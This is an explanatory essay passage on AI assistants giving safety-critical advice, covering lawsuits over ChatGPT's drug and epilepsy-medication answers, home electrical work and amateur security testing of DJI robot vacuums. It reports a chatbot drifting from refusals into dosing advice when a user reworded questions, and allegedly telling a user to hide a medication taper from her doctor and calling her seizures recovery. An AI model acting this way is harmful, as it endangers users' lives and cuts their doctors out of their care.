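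The condition about alcohol had a similar weakness. ChatGPT phrased it as an "only if" and left Nelson, a young man who was drunk and high, to apply it to himself. It could have asked whether he had been drinking and waited for the reply. Commenting on the case, Smollin complained that AI doesn't ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

Much good safety advice gives practical instructions after a warning. Such instructions are justified if they lower the risk compared with what the person would otherwise do. The advice to lie propped up probably did, because it makes choking on vomit less likely. The stated amount could be defended on the same grounds, as an upper limit for someone who was going to take Xanax anyway. But Nelson had asked whether Xanax would help, and hadn't said he was going to take it. "No, and it could stop your breathing" would have answered his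 question.

Rob Eleveld, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE that general-purpose models can never be safe on such questions because their training data includes so much false material from the internet. He wants health products to use only vetted information. Vetting would help with many errors, but it might not have prevented this one, because ChatGPT already had the relevant fact and gave the advice anyway.

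### How safeguards weaken over a long relationship

In an August 2025 blog post, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. Each time the user writes, the model receives the developer's instructions, any stored notes about the user, and as much of the conversation as fits into its *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. In a long chat, this text can include hundreds of friendly messages about drugs, and the safety training can have less effect because those messages make another one like them the natural continuation.

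Nelson's parents argue that two design choices made this worse. According to PPC Land's summary of their account, GPT-4o's context window was short, so earlier refusals and warnings dropped out of it, while the memory feature carried details of his drug use and preferences from one conversation to the next. Both claims could be true, because the memory feature could retain that a user takes kratom and likes a certain effect after the reasons for caution had been lost. SFGATE reports that Nelson's stored history was full by the time he died.

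The eighteen months as a whole are weak evidence for this kind of drift, however. OpenAI replaced the model partway through, and by the complaint's own account the refusals stopped after that. A new user who asked the same questions in 2025 might have got similar answers. Nelson had also learned how to phrase his requests. Changes within single conversations are better evidence. In February 2025, ChatGPT went from a flat "not safe" to detailed advice after he changed a couple of words. On 17 May, it declared an emergency and within ten hours was reassuring him about blurred vision, presumably with no change of model.

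Smollin sees this as a general pattern. He says in Lassen News that chatbots often start with good advice but can drift into unsafe answers when users ask the same thing in different ways. He gives no measurements, but his impression as a clinician matches the logs.

Memory could have made ChatGPT more careful. A pharmacist grows more cautious when a customer comes back too soon for the same sedative. ChatGPT had a note of a severe drug problem and, two weeks before the end, a report of a massive overdose. Either was a good reason to treat the next question about Xanax as more dangerous than the same question from a stranger.

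### What a better final answer would have contained

A better answer at 12:21 a.m. would have declined to name any amount of Xanax and explained that the combined effect of kratom and Xanax on breathing can be greater than the sum of their separate effects. It would have added that nausea after that much kratom may be a sign that the nervous system is slowing down, in which case he needed medical attention, not another drug. It would have told him, without scolding, that he could stop breathing, and given him the numbers for Poison Control and for SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance use and mental health. It would also have said that an AI system could not assess his condition.

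The better answer withholds one dangerous piece of information and gives Nelson everything else that bears on his safety. The assistant doesn't have to refuse to discuss drugs. Nelson received that kind of refusal in 2023 and learned nothing from it.

ChatGPT should probably also have asked whether he had drunk alcohol or taken anything else, and whether anyone was with him. A yes to the first question would have made a worrying situation urgent. The second matters because someone whose breathing is failing gets sleepy and may not notice, and his mother was in the same house and could have watched him. An assistant can tell a user to wake somebody, list the signs that person should watch for (slow or shallow breathing, bluish lips, being hard to rouse), and say that any of them means calling an ambulance.

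### Bowen Wan and the danger of stopping a medicine

Stopping a medicine can be as dangerous as taking too much of it. The body adjusts to some drugs, and stopping them suddenly can cause severe reactions, including seizures in people who have taken benzodiazepines for a long time. Other medicines control an illness that can return when the patient stops taking them.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, had taken lamotrigine for epilepsy for several years. When Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and memory and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. They allege that the chatbot "designed a tapering schedule" for the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

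EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes the alleged events. In mid-January, GPT-4o gave the daughter a plan to gradually stop taking lamotrigine, her epilepsy drug, in under a month. Before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, it advised her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and ChatGPT praised the decision. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a term for deaths in people with epilepsy for which doctors find no other explanation. Her blood lamotrigine level was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's reference range.

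The complaint also alleges that she had seizures and other symptoms as the dose fell, and that ChatGPT described them as part of recovery, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). If so, the chatbot explained away the clearest sign that the plan was failing. WPXI also reports that The New York Times examined the logs and found that Wan raised concerns about the taper with ChatGPT at least 158 times, and that it only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them.

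A person who asks about the same plan 158 times is uneasy about it, and an assistant that noticed the repetition would have had good reason to tell her she needed to see someone who could examine her.

It is unclear whether the taper killed her, and no court has tested the claim. This kind of death also happens to people who take their medicine as prescribed, although frequent uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk. It is also unclear whether the initial schedule was too fast. The US label for lamotrigine warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures and calls for a gradual reduction, and the plan as first described took longer overall than the label's minimum. WPXI reports an allegation that ChatGPT later sped up the taper, and KIRO 7's *Seattle woman's family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports that the suit alleges a rapid taper.

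But a label's instructions for stopping the drug apply only once a patient and her doctor have decided that she should stop. If lamotrigine was all that prevented her seizures, they could return even if she reduced it slowly. A doctor might have tried a lower dose or a different medicine for her speech problems, and would have told her what to do if she had a seizure. The most harmful advice in the complaint may therefore be to keep quiet at the appointment. Both the doctor and the blood test could have revealed the mistake.

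OpenAI responded much as it had in the Nelson case. Pusateri called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that is no longer available. OpenAI says it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died. Replacing the model may well have removed its worst behavior, but OpenAI's reply does not show how newer models respond to one user over many months.

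### What poison specialists say an assistant can judge

Smollin and his colleagues at the California Poison Control System don't trust an assistant to evaluate an exposure. In Lassen News, they give a rule of thumb: call a poison centre first whenever a question begins with something like "I accidentally took" or "my child ate".

A model that always asked the questions a specialist would ask before it answered would address much of that criticism, but other differences between a model and a specialist are harder to remove. Smollin told SFGATE that AI can't pick up on verbal cues or body language. Even on the telephone, a specialist can hear slurred speech or laboured breathing, which a typed message doesn't convey.

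She can also call back. In Nelson's last conversation with ChatGPT, it invited him to return in an hour if he still felt sick, which only works if the user is awake. A text assistant that waits for the next message cannot tell whether a user who stops replying has recovered, so when an overdose is possible it should refer the user to someone who can check on them.

### What tests of accuracy measure

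According to SFGATE, OpenAI gave the version Nelson used 32% on realistic health conversations and 0% on a harder set, and a more advanced model still scored below 70% on the realistic set in August 2025. Graders award and deduct points for many features of an answer, such as whether it asks for missing information, so a score of 32% means that the answers lacked most of what the graders wanted, not that two-thirds of them were false.

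A second test looked at emergencies. According to PPC Land, clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers collected 960 responses to them. OpenAI's system failed to recognise more than half of the high-risk emergencies, and the cases it underrated included respiratory failure. The plaintiffs in the Nelson case cited this study, so it is unlikely to be the one most favourable to OpenAI. But it measures whether the system tells people to get help, the step missing from Nelson's last conversation.

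Neither test directly measures whether a model gets a dose or an interaction right. HRIPBench, a benchmark built on questions from people who use drugs, comes closer. High accuracy on such questions would be welcome, especially for parents converting milligrams to millilitres, which has one right answer that a model can compute. It would be less evidence of how a model would handle someone like Nelson. To catch what went wrong with him, a test would need to leave out a vital fact, such as the alcohol, and check whether the model asks for it. The test would also have to run for hours, with a user who keeps rewording the question and asks not to hear about the risks. It would need to mark the model down for any advice that contradicts its earlier warning.

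## When the assistant cannot see the danger: home electrical work

Sam Nelson could have told ChatGPT that he had been drinking if it had asked. But someone replacing a light fitting often can't tell an assistant about the wiring, because it is above the ceiling and he hasn't seen it either.

### What correct instructions leave out

A guide to replacing a light fitting describes a typical installation, but the reader's house may differ. Britain changed its standard cable colours in the 2000s, so a house with a newer extension can contain both sets. An assistant can explain this but can't tell which colours are above the user's ceiling.

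The assistant also can't tell whether the power is off. A user who says it is off may have only turned off the wall switch, which can leave parts of the fitting live, or may have switched off the wrong circuit because the fuse box was mislabelled. An electrician tests the wires with a voltage tester rather than relying on switches or labels.

The assistant also can't see the user's tools or how skilled he is. Anyone can read that a connection should be tight, but it takes practice to know what tight enough feels like. A beginner may also be stripping cable with a kitchen knife, and he won't mention it unless the assistant asks.

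Electrical Safety First, a British charity, surveyed almost 1,000 electricians in 2016 about the amateur work they had to repair. According to its *Advice for DIYers*, the most common mistakes were cutting through power leads, drilling into wiring and trying to repair something while it was still switched on, none of which a better wiring diagram would prevent. A third of the electricians had seen shocks caused by botched DIY and 15% had seen a fire, but these figures don't show how often amateur jobs go wrong, because each electrician had seen many such jobs.

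### Faults that stay hidden

People usually judge an electrical job by whether the light comes on, which is a poor test. A loose connection has extra resistance, and it gives off heat at the rate

P = I² × R

where I is the current and R is the resistance of the connection. On a 230-volt supply, a 10-watt lamp draws about 0.04 amps and a 2,300-watt heater draws 10. The current is 230 times as large, so the same bad connection gives off roughly 50,000 times as much heat. A socket can therefore run a lamp for years and start to burn when a new tenant plugs in a heater.

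A missing earth connection is even harder to notice. The earth wire carries almost no current in normal use, so a metal lamp works without it. If a live wire later comes loose inside, the metal can become live too, and the next person to touch it gets a shock.

The Queensland Government's *Don't do your own electrical work* warns that the danger from amateur work may appear only when something else fails, or may develop over time. It can hurt anyone who uses the installation. An assistant gets no useful feedback from such a job, because the user reports that the light works and neither of them has any reason to check the work again.

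Licensed electricians make hidden errors too. In a case listed in Powerlogic's *Electrical Incidents and Prosecutions (Jan-June 2026)* (2026), an electrician swapped two conductors at the meter of a home in Geraldton, Western Australia, and people in the home got shocks. The fine was A$5,000. Householders pay electricians partly to test the work afterwards, which an amateur with no test equipment can't do.

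### How many people get hurt

Official statistics rarely separate people who were doing their own wiring from people who touched a faulty appliance. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that electrocutions involving consumer products killed about 60 people a year from 2002 to 2004. Its previous counting method had given about 170 a year for 2001 to 2003, so most of the apparent fall comes from the change in method.

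*D.I.Y. Facts and Statistics*, from the American electrical safety charity ESFI, gives a later average of about 70 such deaths a year and attributes nearly 14% of them, or around ten a year, to household, damaged or exposed wiring. Some of those ten were probably not doing any electrical work.

Fires do more damage. In 2000 the CPSC estimated that electrical equipment was involved in more than 41,000 home fires a year, which killed about 350 people and injured over 1,400. These figures are old, and they include fires from overloaded extension cords and hot light bulbs as well as bad wiring.

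Recent figures from elsewhere are mixed. Energy Safe Victoria (2025) recorded no deaths from electricity, gas or carbon monoxide in the Australian state in 2024–25, and four serious injuries, down from 15. WorkSafe New Zealand received no reports of notifiable electric shock accidents in 2025, for the first time in 33 years, though it received 13 reports of non-notifiable ones. In Ontario, however, electrical deaths outside work rose by 40% over a decade while workplace deaths fell by 59%, according to ElectricalIndustry.ca's *ESA Releases 2024 Ontario Electrical Safety Report* (2025). Because these deaths are so rare, a few more or fewer can change the percentage substantially.

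DIY attempts lead to nearly half of all severe electric shocks in the home, according to Electrical Safety First research cited by the British consumer organisation Which? (2019). Many people take this risk knowingly. In a YouGov survey paid for by NICEIC, which certifies electricians, 30% of UK adults had attempted electrical DIY and 89% agreed that some domestic electrical work could be dangerous or life-threatening (Professional Electrician, *NICEIC finds that almost one in three people risk safety*).

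Most of those attempts presumably ended without an injury, so a person can do several jobs badly and conclude that he is good at them.

### Who may do the work

England and Queensland regulate the same jobs differently. Planning Portal's *Electrics* explains that England's building regulations do not restrict who may do electrical work at home. They require an independent check of riskier, *notifiable* jobs unless the installer belongs to an approved scheme and can certify their own work. Queensland requires a licence for nearly all electrical work, with fines of up to A$40,000 for unlicensed work. If the work exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury, the maximum penalty is A$600,000 or five years in prison.

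| Job | England | Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a light fitting | Householder may do it, usually without notifying anyone | Licensed electrician only |
| Replacing the plug on an extension lead | Outside the building regulations | Licensed electrician only |
| Adding a new circuit or replacing the fuse box | Householder may do it, but must notify building control first and have it inspected | Licensed electrician only |
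| Altering a circuit close to a bath or shower | As for a new circuit | Licensed electrician only |

Under English law, small jobs are still expected to meet the national wiring standard, including its testing requirements. Richmond Council's *Building Regulations and electrical works* classes replacing sockets, switches and ceiling roses as minor work that householders can do themselves if a competent person tests the result. Planning Portal suggests that householders who do their own work have an electrician check it.

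An assistant can use the English list as a rough scale of risk. Experts wrote it, anyone can look it up, and it depends on facts the user can report reliably, such as which room he is in, rather than on his opinion of his own skill. An assistant could reasonably explain more about a like-for-like replacement in a bedroom than about a new circuit for a shower.

But the list grades jobs by how much checking they need, and a person can still die doing a job that needs the least. Planning Portal itself warns that non-notifiable work can be unsafe. The list also doesn't account for the condition of a particular house. Queensland's rule hardly grades jobs at all, since it puts work on a plug and work on a fuse box in the same category. It is mainly useful for identifying when instructions would help someone break the law.

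The assistant also has to know which law applies, because the lists of notifiable work differ even within Britain. For example, adding a power point in a kitchen is notifiable in Wales but not in England.

### What is known about AI advice

The best-documented incident so far is a legal failure with no reported injury. A customer in Queensland asked the chatbot of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The chatbot gave six steps, according to Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025). Only a licensed electrician may do that job in Queensland, though the steps might have been fine in England.

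Bunnings responded by putting a notice above the chat box and strengthening its safeguards so that the chatbot would refer any request about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. Applied literally, this rule would turn away a customer who only wants to know whether a hot plug is dangerous, even though he needs an answer immediately. Bunnings has since announced Buddy, a more capable assistant built with Google Cloud. Because Buddy guides customers through whole projects, it matters more where it stops helping.

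As of December 2026, there appear to be no well-documented public cases of an AI assistant's advice on home wiring causing an injury or fire. This is weak evidence that such advice is safe, because investigators who find a burnt socket have little reason to ask whether its installer consulted an AI assistant, and some wiring faults introduced in 2026 may not cause a fire until the 2030s.

People do use AI for help with home electrical work. In a survey of 2,002 UK adults in late 2025, paid for by the insurer Aviva, 10% had used it for help with rewiring a light fitting or replacing a socket, and 8% for a fuse box or circuit breaker. Aviva's *AI meets DIY* (2026) also gives 39% for electrical work, but that figure includes boilers and dishwashers. About 70% said they had completed their task successfully, which for electrical jobs probably means only that the equipment switched on.

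Other surveys suggest less enthusiasm. In a February 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, paid for by the home repair company HomeServe, 16% said they would consider using AI for installing lighting, a thermostat or a socket, according to its *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI*. In a survey by the insurer Allianz UK, only 1% said they would turn to AI first for jobs around the home, according to Claims Magazine's *No room for AI when it comes to DIY* (2025). The questions differ enough that all of these results could be right.

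*2 in 5 Homeowners Turn to AI for Home Repair Advice*, from the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors, reports that more than two in five US homeowners surveyed by the company Guardian Service had asked AI about repairs or maintenance, and that 42% did not trust it with electrical work. Korea Daily, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 13% had used AI to guide electrical work. About one in four had put off calling an expert because AI labelled a problem "non-urgent". If the problem is a socket that smells of burning, that delay may be riskier than any set of instructions.

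### Whether a camera helps

A photograph shows an assistant some of what a visiting electrician would see, and current models read the text in photographs very well. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on computer-generated photographs of solar installations and vehicle repairs. The models averaged at least 0.90 out of 1 on eight of the ten reading tasks, such as copying out the labels in a fuse box.

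The models did much worse on small parts and on how objects touch. Asked whether any wire touched the roof, they scored 0.57 on average, and the best model scored 0.74. They also called upright tape measures tilted 75% of the time. Models that read text well were not detectably better at these judgements, so an assistant's success at reading a faded label gives a user little reason to trust its opinion of an electrical connection in the same photograph.

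Models also miss hazards when they have to look for them. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had models move through simulated homes and report dangers. GPT-5.5 found 28.7% of the electric shock hazards, and only about a quarter of its shock reports were correct. A human inspector, tested on a smaller sample, found 87.5%. The shock hazards were appliances in contact with water, which should be easier to see than a damaged wire. Newer or specially trained models may do better. A small model that the researchers trained on inspections beat every commercial model they tested.

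Models vary widely in how well they spot hazards in ordinary pictures of homes. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, mostly from 2025. When asked whether a scene contained a hazard, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 75.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.9%, which is worse than a coin toss. Electrical hazards were the largest group in the collection, but only 250 of the 3,801 examples showed exposed or damaged wiring. Most of the rest showed hazards such as loose cords and overloaded sockets.

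Live video ought to help most, because the assistant could interrupt before a mistake, but current systems seem poor at this. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on recordings of people doing tasks such as making coffee with a remote instructor's guidance. It scored each system from 0 to 1 on whether it gave necessary guidance unprompted and in time to be useful. Every system, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, scored below 0.07, while the human instructors scored above 0.88. The researchers built the standard from those same instructors' remarks, which favors the humans, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it all.

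Much of the difficulty was knowing when to speak. On one set of recordings, Gemini's score rose from 0.063 to 0.259 when the researchers told it when to speak. A version of the researchers' own system that made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute caught more of the important moments, but only 2% of those remarks were correct and well timed, so a user would soon stop listening.

The systems generally did better when the user asked a direct question. Someone working with a live video assistant should therefore pause and ask at each step, and never take its silence as approval. Training may narrow the gap. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 223.7 hours of video for teaching and testing this kind of coaching, in areas such as cooking and fitness.

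None of these experiments tested advice on an open light fitting, so they are indirect evidence about wiring. Even with better vision, an assistant could not tell by sight whether a wire is live, or see a joint inside a wall.

### A light fitting that does not match the guide

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her replace a ceiling light. The assistant should first ask where she lives and which room the light is in. If she is in Queensland, it can help her choose a fitting and find a licensed electrician, but it should not explain how to connect the light. If she is in England and the light is in her bedroom, she can legally do the job herself, and the assistant can discuss what it involves and what she would need to do it safely.

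Before she starts, the assistant should also agree with her on a *stopping point*, a condition under which she will leave the job alone and call an electrician. Good stopping points for this job include finding wires that differ from the guide, seeing anything scorched or brittle, or having no reliable way to confirm that the power is off. Such a condition is much easier to accept in advance than when the old light is on the floor and the room is getting dark, because by then she will be tempted to guess.

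She removes the cover and finds more wires than the guide shows, in different colours. She sends a photograph and asks which wire goes where. The assistant could describe the most likely arrangement, and in most houses it might be right. But several arrangements can look alike from below, and a wrong guess may still produce a working light with a hidden fault.

A good answer would start by telling her not to touch the wires. It would then ask whether the circuit is off at the fuse box and whether she has disconnected anything, because her next step depends on the reply. If she hasn't disconnected anything, she can keep the circuit off and leave the old fitting where it is. If bare wires are hanging from the ceiling, she also needs to keep other people away and make sure nobody switches the circuit back on. If she has had a shock, she needs medical advice before anything else.

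The assistant should then say plainly that this is the stopping point they agreed on and that somebody has to test the wires on site. It can still help her find a registered electrician and write a short description of what she found, to send with the photograph. If she can't afford a visit this week, a plug-in lamp on another circuit will light the room in the meantime.

Some capable amateurs would find this irritating, because they could have sorted out the mismatch themselves with a proper tester. They will sometimes pay for an unnecessary call-out. I think that is a fair price when the alternative is a guess from a photograph, and users whose wiring matches the guide don't have to pay it.

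## When harm falls on others and depends on permission: amateur security testing

A badly wired light endangers the people in one house, usually including the person who wired it, but someone testing computer security can cause trouble for thousands of strangers while staying safe themselves.

Security testing means looking for weaknesses in a computer system so that the owner can fix them before a criminal uses them. Professionals do it for a fee, while amateurs do it to learn, out of curiosity, or for *bug bounties*, the rewards that some companies pay for reports of flaws.

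### Permission and its limits

Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by using a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from anyone who does. The definition doesn't mention method or motive. A woman who tries to break into her own old laptop has the right to control access to it, so she commits no offence. If she does the same to her flatmate's laptop without asking, to show him that his password is weak, she may be committing a crime.

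The words "he knows it is" protect some honest mistakes. Someone who mistypes an address and reaches a stranger's computer doesn't know he lacks permission, but he does if he notices and carries on. An assistant's warning can therefore change a user's legal position, because a user who has read "this system isn't yours" will struggle to claim ignorance later. The Act has a separate offence for unauthorised acts that impair a computer, which a person can commit by being reckless about the damage, even without intending it.

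Authorisation comes with a *scope*, which sets out the systems a tester may examine, the kinds of test he may run, and what he must do with any data he finds. A retailer might invite tests of its website but exclude the payment pages because another company runs them. Amateurs can easily get scope wrong, since it is hard to tell who owns what online. The owner of a website may rent the server it runs on, and a home router may belong to the internet provider. A friend in a company's IT department may give permission without having the authority to do so.

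### How the accidents happen

A tester can target the wrong system through a slip, such as typing a wrong digit in an address, or through a mistake in Reason's sense, such as assuming that everything with a company's name on it belongs to that company.

When amateur testers disrupt a system, it is usually because they didn't know how fragile it was. Automated testing tools send requests much faster than a person could, which may make an old machine stop responding. A beginner who checks a clinic's website might not know that the appointment system runs on the same computer.

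A tester may also come across strangers' data. He may see the first record by accident, but if he reads ten more out of curiosity, he is committing a violation. He can also do harm when he reports the flaw. If he posts it publicly before the owner has fixed it, criminals learn about it too. If he asks the company for money before he will give details, the message reads like blackmail, even if he is only hoping for a reward.

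AI coding assistants make some of these accidents more likely. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that these tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. A user can now run code he couldn't have written himself and gain access to a system he doesn't understand.

But an assistant that runs a program can often see the output, so it may see the first sign of trouble, sometimes before the user does. With home wiring, the danger was behind a ceiling and the assistant had to rely on the user's description.

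### One vacuum cleaner among 7,000

In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller because it sounded fun. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to build a remote control app. Azdoufal is a software engineer who leads AI strategy for a holiday rental company, so he knew how to program but was an amateur at security. Sean Hollister reported the story in The Verge, and his report survives in Digitpatrox's repost, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

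His app identified itself to the servers with the digital key for his own vacuum. The servers should have given him access to only that machine, but they gave him an owner's access to roughly 7,000. He said he could steer them, see and hear through their cameras and microphones, and watch them draw floor plans of people's homes. He said he had tried this out with a friend.

Azdoufal demonstrated the access to Hollister on a Tuesday in February. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Hollister wondered whether the AI had hallucinated the robots, so he asked for the serial number of a Romo that a colleague was reviewing. With that number, Azdoufal could see that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.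 He could no longer use its camera or microphone, because DJI had already restricted that access after he and Hollister contacted the company.

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told Hollister that it had fixed the issue the previous week. It later acknowledged that its first update, on 8 February, had not reached all its servers, and said it had completed a second on 10 February. By the morning after the demonstration, Azdoufal's program could not reach any robots, even his own.

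The two sides still disagree about who found the flaw first. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* dates the discovery to a routine internal review in late January, after which two independent researchers reported the same problem through the company's bug bounty programme. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first, and complains that the company answered him only with robotic messages on X. DJI found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. It had earlier told Hollister that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". That description is hard to reconcile with a laptop collecting messages from 6,700 machines, unless DJI meant only access to live video.

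Azdoufal had been posting about this on X as it happened. When Hollister said some people would think he had given DJI too little time, he replied that he hadn't hacked anything or exposed sensitive data, and that he wasn't a security professional. He admitted he didn't follow the rules, but thought following them would have left the hole open longer.

DJI seems to have rewarded him later. According to DroneDJ (2026), he shared an email in which the company promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries, and DJI confirmed that it had paid an unnamed researcher.

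### What a prudent assistant could have told him

Hollister doesn't report whether Claude Code warned Azdoufal. The project was harmless as he conceived it, and refusing to help him steer his own vacuum would have been overcautious. But a prudent assistant could have pointed out at the start that he owned the vacuum but not DJI's servers. It could then have limited the app to his own serial number and agreed with him on a stopping point, as with the light fitting. The program would disconnect if any other device responded.

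Once other people's robots responded, the right advice was to stop. To report the problem, he needed a short note of what he had done and when, and DJI's address for security reports, but not a count of the robots. An assistant running the program could have stopped it and explained why. By then it would also have had good reason to decline to build anything that collected more data.

After stopping, he could still have got proof from people who agreed to a test. He had good reason to want it, because companies often ignore a report without proof, such as "I think I saw someone else's vacuum." He didn't need to map everyone else's vacuums. His friend's was enough to show that the servers failed to check who owned what, and the reviewer's was enough to show Hollister that DJI's repair was incomplete.

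He also gave a limited, read-only version of his app to Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive, who used it to watch the camera on his own Romo. Dambricourt gave The Verge a map of robots much like the one Hollister had seen, so the app apparently showed him other people's devices too. An assistant should have advised against sharing the app until DJI had fixed the vulnerability, because somebody could lose or misuse each extra copy.

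Azdoufal's argument for going public has some merit, since DJI announced a complete repair too soon. But an assistant could have told him about options between silence and live posting, such as giving DJI a deadline or reporting the flaw to a coordinator like CERT/CC. This centre at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports to manufacturers and normally makes flaws public after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix. Hollister took a middle course with another flaw that Azdoufal had found, telling readers it was serious but withholding the details until DJI had had more time.

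### Why the user's consent is not enough

An adult who climbs a ladder to change his own light fitting can accept the risk of a fall. Because he would bear the injury, his consent removes much of the objection other people might have. But he can't accept a risk on other people's behalf. If a user says he knows and accepts the risks, that may be a good reason to tell him more about a danger to himself. It is irrelevant if he wants to test a hospital's network, because the patients bear the risk and nobody has asked them.

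The owner's permission has a similar limit, because an owner can't consent on behalf of the people whose data is on the system. A hotel manager can hire a locksmith to test the bedroom doors, but she can't give him permission to go through the guests' suitcases. DJI could have authorised Azdoufal to test its servers, but not to watch a family's kitchen in another country. A careful tester therefore stops when he reaches personal data, even on a system he has permission to test.

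Most people accept that drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them, so a lack of permission doesn't always make a risk wrong. But drivers have licences and insurance and must obey rules that the public has had some say in, whereas an amateur tester sets his own limits. The owners of those 7,000 vacuums were also probably better off because an honest man found the flaw before a dishonest one did, and many would have agreed to let him look for it if he had asked. But they would probably have agreed only to his finding the flaw and reporting it, and he did much more than that.

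So an assistant should give little weight to a user's willingness to take a risk when the harm would fall on others. It should ask whose system it is and who has agreed to the test. It usually can't check the answer, any more than it can check a claim of expertise, but asking may lead a sincere user to think about permission for the first time. If nobody has agreed, the assistant can help the user practise somewhere that puts nobody at risk. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, offers a free, deliberately insecure online shop for this purpose, which learners can run on their own computers.

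### What protects people who act in good faith

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith. They must also work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws in order to extort money, even if they call it research.

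This policy covers many amateurs but leaves some gaps. Someone like Azdoufal finds the flaw while trying to play with his vacuum, not while doing security research, so it is unclear how "solely" would apply to him. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors. It doesn't bind the states or other countries, or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it without Congress.

Many organisations publish a disclosure policy that tells outsiders how to report flaws, and the better ones include a *safe harbour*, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has written a template policy for other federal agencies. An agency that adopts it agrees to treat testing as authorised if the tester makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The tester must avoid disrupting the service, stop as soon as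 they confirm a flaw or come across sensitive data, and allow a reasonable time for repairs before publishing. If a third party sues the tester, the agency promises only to make it known that it authorised the testing, since it can't waive another organisation's rights.

The protection depends on the owner's wording and goodwill. In 2017 the security researcher Kevin Finisterre was due $30,000 from DJI's bounty programme, the same sum that Azdoufal says the company promised him nine years later. According to DroneXL (2026), more than 130 emails followed, along with a confidentiality agreement that four lawyers separately called extremely risky and a thinly veiled threat under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account, and DJI publicly called him a hacker. Azdoufal fared much better, even though he posted on X as he went along and Finisterre had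 reported through the official programme, so a beginner cannot tell in advance how he will be treated.

Britain offers less protection. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add a defence for researchers to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. In May 2026 the government included reform of the Act in its plans for a National Security Bill. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the proposals, who described a very narrow defence. It would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals, hold a professional accreditation that only about 300 people have, and do the work themselves. The proposals don't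 address whether a test by an AI agent would count as the researcher's own work.

The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry figures reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules and haven't reported trouble prosecuting criminals. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that a defence tied to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be wider. The version described in May would still leave almost all hobbyists relying on prosecutors to decide that a case against them isn't in the public interest.

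Well-meaning amateurs face the most legal risk when they accidentally find a flaw in a system whose owner has published no disclosure policy. They also face risk if they go a little too far in confirming the flaw, or if the people affected live in several countries. An assistant can't remove that risk, but it can tell them to look for a disclosure policy before they start testing, and to get legal advice before they write to a company that has none.

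### Verification by AI companies

The most capable models can now do much of a professional tester's work, and their developers limit who may use them for it. OpenAI's scheme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's help page and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describe the arrangements below, as they stood in late 2026.

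| Who | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, without verification | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | Much the same, including finding flaws in one's own source code |
| Approved individuals and organisations | *Daybreak Blue*: fewer refusals on some models for work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws | *Defense Access*: similar defensive work, on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
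| Approved organisations only | *Daybreak Red*: advanced authorised assessments, and access to specialised models | *Red Team Access*: authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks); *Specialized Access*: the same for critical infrastructure |

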